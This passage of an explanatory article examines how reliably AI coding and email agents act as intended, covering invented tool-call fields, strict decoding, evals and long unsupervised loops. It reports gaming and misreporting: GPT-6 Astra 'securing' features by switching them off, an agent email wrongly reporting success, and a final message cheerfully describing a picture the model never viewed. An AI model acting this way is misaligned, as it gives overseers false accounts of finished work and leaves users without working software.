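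Ronacher's position lies between the two. He wanted the agent to know what had failed but doubted that it needed the full output of every failure. This seems the best reading of the evidence, although none of these works compares a full error report, a short note and a complete deletion on the same tasks. It is also cheap if the builder does it early. The harness can save a long error report to the shared file system and put only a brief description and the file's path into the context, so nothing has to be deleted later. The model can open the file if it needs the details.

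## How reliably does such an agent act as intended?

An agent with a cheap, tidy context can still fail to do what its builder intended. It may make tool calls in a form the harness doesn't accept, or make only valid calls and still not complete the task. Even if it completes the task, there may be nobody who understands the result well enough to vouch for it. These problems need different checks, and passing one is weak evidence of passing the others.

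### The output tool

Ronacher found that the email agent's loop sometimes ended without the last step, a call to the output tool. When that happened, the recipient got nothing, even if every earlier call was valid and the work was complete.

His team's fix is to have the harness record whether the model has called the output tool. If the loop ends without a call, the harness adds a message encouraging the model to use the tool. Like the reminders that worked in Serval's counting experiment, this one is based on a fact the harness can verify with certainty. But the check can't detect errors in the email itself, so an email that wrongly reports success still passes.

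The tone of the emails was also surprisingly hard to control, harder than the tone of text the model writes directly in the loop. Ronacher could not explain this but guessed it had to do with training. His team tried having Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model, rewrite the messages. This made the agent slower and the messages worse, partly because the second model had too little context about the task. Giving it more of the conversation was expensive and didn't fully solve the problem. The rewritten emails also sometimes included details the team wanted to leave out, such as the steps behind the result.

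A builder could instead drop the output tool and send the loop's final text to the user. The loop normally ends with such text unless it reaches its turn limit, so there would nearly always be something to send. Ronacher's comparison suggests that the tone would also be easier to set. But the agent could no longer send a question or a progress report halfway through, and the final text might make a poor email. In Ronacher's October demonstration, it was a cheerful description of a picture that the model had never looked at.

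### Invented fields

A malformed tool call is easier to detect than a missing email because a program can check the call against the tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments it accepts. The invented fields mentioned earlier are an example of this kind of fault. Ronacher's *Better Models: Worse Tools*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes add them when calling Pi's edit tool, while older Claude models do not.

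The tool replaces pieces of text in a file. A call gives the file's path and a list of edits, each with the old text and the new. This call is valid:

```json
{
  "path": "greeting.py",
  "edits": [
    { "oldText": "Hello", "newText": "Good morning" }
  ]
}
```

This one is not, because the schema has no field called "requireUnique":

```json
{
  "path": "greeting.py",
  "edits": [
    { "oldText": "Hello", "newText": "Good morning", "requireUnique": true }
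  ]
}
```

The invented name varied from call to call, and Ronacher saw "id", "notes", "cost", "matchCase" and many others. In the invalid calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, so the model had produced the right edit and then added nonsense to the end. Pi rejected the call and returned an error, and the model usually tried again.

The fault appeared in some longer sessions where the model read files and diagnosed a problem before writing an edit of several lines. Asking for an edit in a fresh session did not reproduce it. When Ronacher continued a session recorded by the user Petr Baudis, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. If every retry failed at the same rate, an edit would take 1.25 calls on average, so the fault would mostly waste time and tokens. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and strict mode ended the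 failures. These rates are rough because Ronacher doesn't give the number of trials.

If Pi ignored unknown fields, as Anthropic's Claude Code does, the calls that Ronacher inspected would have worked. But an unknown field can contain part of the instruction. Some of the invalid calls had empty fields called "oldText2" and "newText2". If a model put a second edit in them and the harness dropped it, the call would succeed with half the change missing. Rejecting the call makes the fault visible, and a helpful error message can make the retry more likely to work. One programmer in the Hacker News discussion of the post said that Claude gets the syntax of his tools wrong once per session, reads an error that explains the correct form, and then gets it right.

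### Strict mode

Strict mode prevents such calls. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program called the sampler picks one. In constrained decoding, the sampler first rules out all tokens that would break a set of formal rules. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that strict mode takes these rules from the tool schema.

In Pi's case, the model can go wrong just after the quotation mark that closes the new text, where a closing bracket would end the edit and a comma would start another field. Suppose the model gives the bracket a probability of 80% and the comma 20%. An ordinary sampler would then start an invented field one time in five. Because the schema allows no third field, a strict sampler sets the comma's probability to zero, which raises the bracket's to 100%.

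Strict mode guarantees only the form of a tool call. In Anthropic's example, a booking system needs a whole number of passengers, but without strict mode Claude might supply the word "two". Strict mode ensures that the system receives a number, though it may be the wrong one. It also can't make a model call the output tool, because it takes effect only once a call has begun.

Anthropic also limits strict mode to 20 tools per request, with at most 24 optional parameters between them, according to @aeye's *Strict Mode*, the guide to an independent library. When a request exceeds these limits, the library turns off strict mode for the lowest-priority tools without warning, so a builder may rely on a guarantee that no longer applies. Ronacher presumes that Claude Code does without strict mode because of such limits. He used to be sceptical of constrained decoding, which can lower the quality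 of a model's output, but this fault persuaded him that harnesses need stronger guarantees somewhere.

### Why would a newer model be worse?

Ronacher's explanation is a hypothesis about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. He suspects that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes the old text, the new text and one optional field for replacing every occurrence. It doesn't use a nested list, as Pi's does. Ronacher read Claude Code's compressed code and found that it also repairs many faulty calls by accepting alternative field names, converting wrong types and dropping unknown fields. A slightly malformed call therefore still completes the task, so training in such a harness would do little to discourage it.

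Ronacher also guesses that Opus has learned to end an edit with one optional field. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name each time. This would explain why he saw dozens of different names instead of one.

Other research supports the idea that models carry over habits from the tools used in training. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a model with only a command line instead of its predefined tools. The model made tool calls it had learned in training, which the harness could not run. A Mistral model tested in the same way ended 32.8% of its runs without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set of tools. These models were weaker than Opus, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found preferences in stronger models too. Grok 4.20, for example, did better with separate tools for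 viewing and editing files than with a single tool for both.

Neither result shows that a forgiving harness causes the fault. OpenAI also trains its models to use one particular editing tool, but the Codex models that Ronacher tested had no such trouble with Pi, so training on one tool is not enough to cause it. If his hypothesis is right, the silent repairs must matter as well. Only Anthropic could confirm the hypothesis, because outsiders can't see how the company trains its models.

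Users have reported similar trouble elsewhere. The developer of another program built on Pi saw Claude Fable fail on one edit in five or six. A Claude Code user found that Opus 4.8 repeatedly produced malformed calls to outside tools. Retrying did not help, but switching to Opus 4.7 fixed the problem immediately. Willison asked whether harnesses like Pi should offer several edit tools and use whichever suits the chosen model. That would fit the evidence, but one of Pi's main attractions is that users can move a conversation from one model to another, and this would make that harder.

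### Testing and evals

A builder can test a single prompt by giving an outside testing service a list of inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected answers. An agent's next step depends on much more, including earlier tool results, the files it has saved and any replies from people. An outside service would need all of this to recreate the situation, which is why Ronacher called testing his hardest problem. He wanted evals (repeatable tests of how well a model or agent does a task) based on data recorded from real runs or on test runs that log what the agent does.

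The fault in Pi illustrates the problem, since a simple test in a fresh session would have missed it.

*Wink* (2026) sorted the faults in hundreds of recorded coding-agent runs into departures from the specification, reasoning problems and failed tool calls. An ordinary program can detect some of these faults. For example, a stuck agent often makes the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row.

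Judging whether an agent has done its task is harder, and builders often use another model for this. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people, tested such a judge. When the judge rescored 273 recorded episodes, it reproduced every outcome. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on about 90% of the items sampled, roughly as often as the raters agreed with one another. That rate of agreement is high enough for comparing two versions of an agent over many runs, but too low to rely on for approving one important email.

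Builders can't test a changed agent just by scoring old runs, because the recorded tool results no longer fit once a new prompt or model leads to a different step. From that point on, they need a live or simulated environment, which for an email agent would include simulated people who reply. *LUDIUS* includes such people, and reactions written in advance covered 84% of the cases. A model improvised in another 10%, but its replies changed the result in only 6 of 1,500 episodes. Simulation therefore looks feasible, at least where the builder can anticipate most of what people will do.

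### Right once and right every time

An agent's score also depends on what counts as success. nilenso's *Pi transcript reference tables* gives resolution rates from recorded Pi sessions of 98.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 96.1% for GPT-5.4. It counts an issue as resolved if any session with the same model succeeded, even if it took three attempts. The rates therefore don't measure how often the first attempt works, which someone who delegates a job once needs to know.

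In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap with 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group. These rates don't carry over to other work, because the researchers had picked questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about images. They tested single questions rather than agents to keep the effects of tools and harnesses out of the results.

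Small failure rates add up when an agent repeats the same job. If it does a daily job correctly 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it has only a 54% chance of getting through 20 working days without a failure.

An agent's results can vary far more than this. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on three attempts at the same task under the same conditions. On a different task, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in OpenAI's Codex harness and 42.8 in another harness, OpenCode. Each of those scores comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. To know whether a change has improved an agent, a builder has to repeat the test several times, and each repetition costs as much as a real run.

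### Loops around the loop

Ronacher also had to decide how long an agent should work before a person looks at the result. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026), published in June, discusses a second loop outside the agent loop, in which the harness determines whether the task is finished when the model stops. If it isn't, the harness continues the session, starts a new one or passes the task to another machine.

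Ronacher wrote that this already works "astonishingly well" for some jobs. He had used it to translate his library MiniJinja into the programming language Go. It also suits security scans, research, and performance experiments, in which a machine can measure each attempt and discard the failures. These jobs either transform existing code or produce findings and code that nobody needs to keep.

Ronacher had little success with code meant to last. Models tended to add a defence against each error they met, whereas a good programmer would redesign the system so the error could not occur. A loop makes this worse because every pass can add another defence. The program then looks more robust but becomes harder to understand. He wants to be able to explain the code he ships without first asking a model to explain it. If another model also decides when the work is done, he is no longer sure what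 his role is.

Even so, he doubted that programmers could avoid using loops. Attackers will run loops against everyone's software, so maintainers will probably need their own to keep up. AI Engineer (2026) describes a debate in which the sceptics took a position similar to his. They accepted unattended loops for mechanical work with a clear specification and good tests, but objected to letting a loop decide whether it had built the right thing.

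### Thirty-five hours with Astra

In September, Ronacher tried the approach on a much larger scale, as he describes in *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026). He asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a version of Python with a new kind of thread and different rules for where variables are visible. He left it unsupervised over a weekend, free to organize the work, keep notes and start subagents. When he stopped it after 35 hours, it was still running and had added a net 75,000 lines of code in 79 commits (saved sets of changes). He concluded that it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value".

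The post gives two figures for the tokens used, around 4 billion and around 1 billion. It gives a cost for the lower figure of about $1,200 at OpenAI's developer prices, or roughly $15 per commit.

The agents could edit files, run commands and save their work, but Ronacher objected to the code they wrote. It passed unexplained numbers from one part of the program to another, and code outside the tests began to depend on a function that the model had written for testing. Labels in the task list went from 1, 2 and 3 to "8b2c2b3". The model often edited files with dense throwaway scripts instead of the harness's editing tool, and it wrote some permanent tests in the same cramped style. He suspects that training rewards finishing the task and using few tokens, and gives little weight to whether a person can follow the code. Two of the cramped tests used about 10% fewer tokens than they would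 have with normal formatting.

This single run of a very ambitious project is weak evidence about what Astra can do under supervision, and Ronacher himself called prompting a model this way stupid. But he saw the same habits in his ordinary work with Astra, and earlier models in similar experiments had usually stopped sooner and left software he could understand. As a result, he trusted Astra less and reviewed its work more, and he would not want this even if its failure rate were low.

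### Teams that ship agent-written software

Other teams have released software that agents wrote with little supervision. In November 2026, Amazon published AWS Emulator, which imitates more than 200 of its cloud services on a developer's computer so developers can test programs without an account. According to Goldberg's *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (2026), thousands of agents wrote all of its code. Willison (2026) noted that they made 29,684 commits in the first three weeks. Radar Digital's *AWS Emulator* (2026) reports that no person reviewed the code.

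Building the emulator is similar to the work for which Ronacher recommends loops. The agents had to reproduce something that already existed, and InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) explains that they could start from public, machine-readable descriptions of the services. Amazon can compare the copy with the original, so no one has to read the code to check whether the task is done. Amazon also publishes scores for how faithful the copy is, along with its known limits.

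Spawn, an online game that players change by prompting an agent called Savi, is a stronger counterexample because it is a lasting product with no original to copy. Willison quotes Jacob Sansbury, who helps build the game, as saying that a swarm of Claude Fable agents develops it autonomously and releases changes every hour, at a cost of over $3 million a month in tokens. Savi files bug reports, and another agent decides what to do about each one. A player who hits a bug usually gets a fix within an hour.

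Spawn relies heavily on catching mistakes after release. Its team can undo a broken change in 30 seconds and breaks things on purpose to test the recovery. Willison thought this was working surprisingly well for a game but had trouble imagining it for software with higher stakes. This approach would not suit Ronacher's agent, because nobody can take back an email after someone has read it.

Sansbury also reports that his team used GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. Astra had secured the insecure features by switching them off, with notes to turn them on again after the fixes. Neither checking that the tool calls were valid nor running a narrow test would have caught this failure.

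Willison quotes three engineers, writing about Anthropic's Claude Code team, who think that asking whether a person has read the code is too crude a way to decide if anyone can vouch for it. They prefer to ask what could go wrong with a change and which automated or human check should catch it. Anthropic has a practical reason for this view, since it merged more than 30,000 code changes a day in September, up from about 2,500 in May. Willison agrees that reading every line has never been the most effective way to check a change.

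Ronacher sets a higher standard. In *The Tower Keeps Rising* (Ronacher, 2026), he argued that programmers used to learn how a system worked because they had to read each other's code and ask questions before changing it. Agents remove much of that effort, so teams lose some of their shared understanding. Automated checks can't replace that understanding, because they cover only what somebody thought to test. When requirements change, a team also needs to know why the system is built as it is.

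Some teams combine the two approaches. Willison and his colleague Alex Garcia spent almost a week fixing security flaws that AI models had found in Datasette, Willison's open-source data tool. For most of the flaws, one of them created a test that exposed the problem and the other fixed it, so two people and several models had looked at each one.
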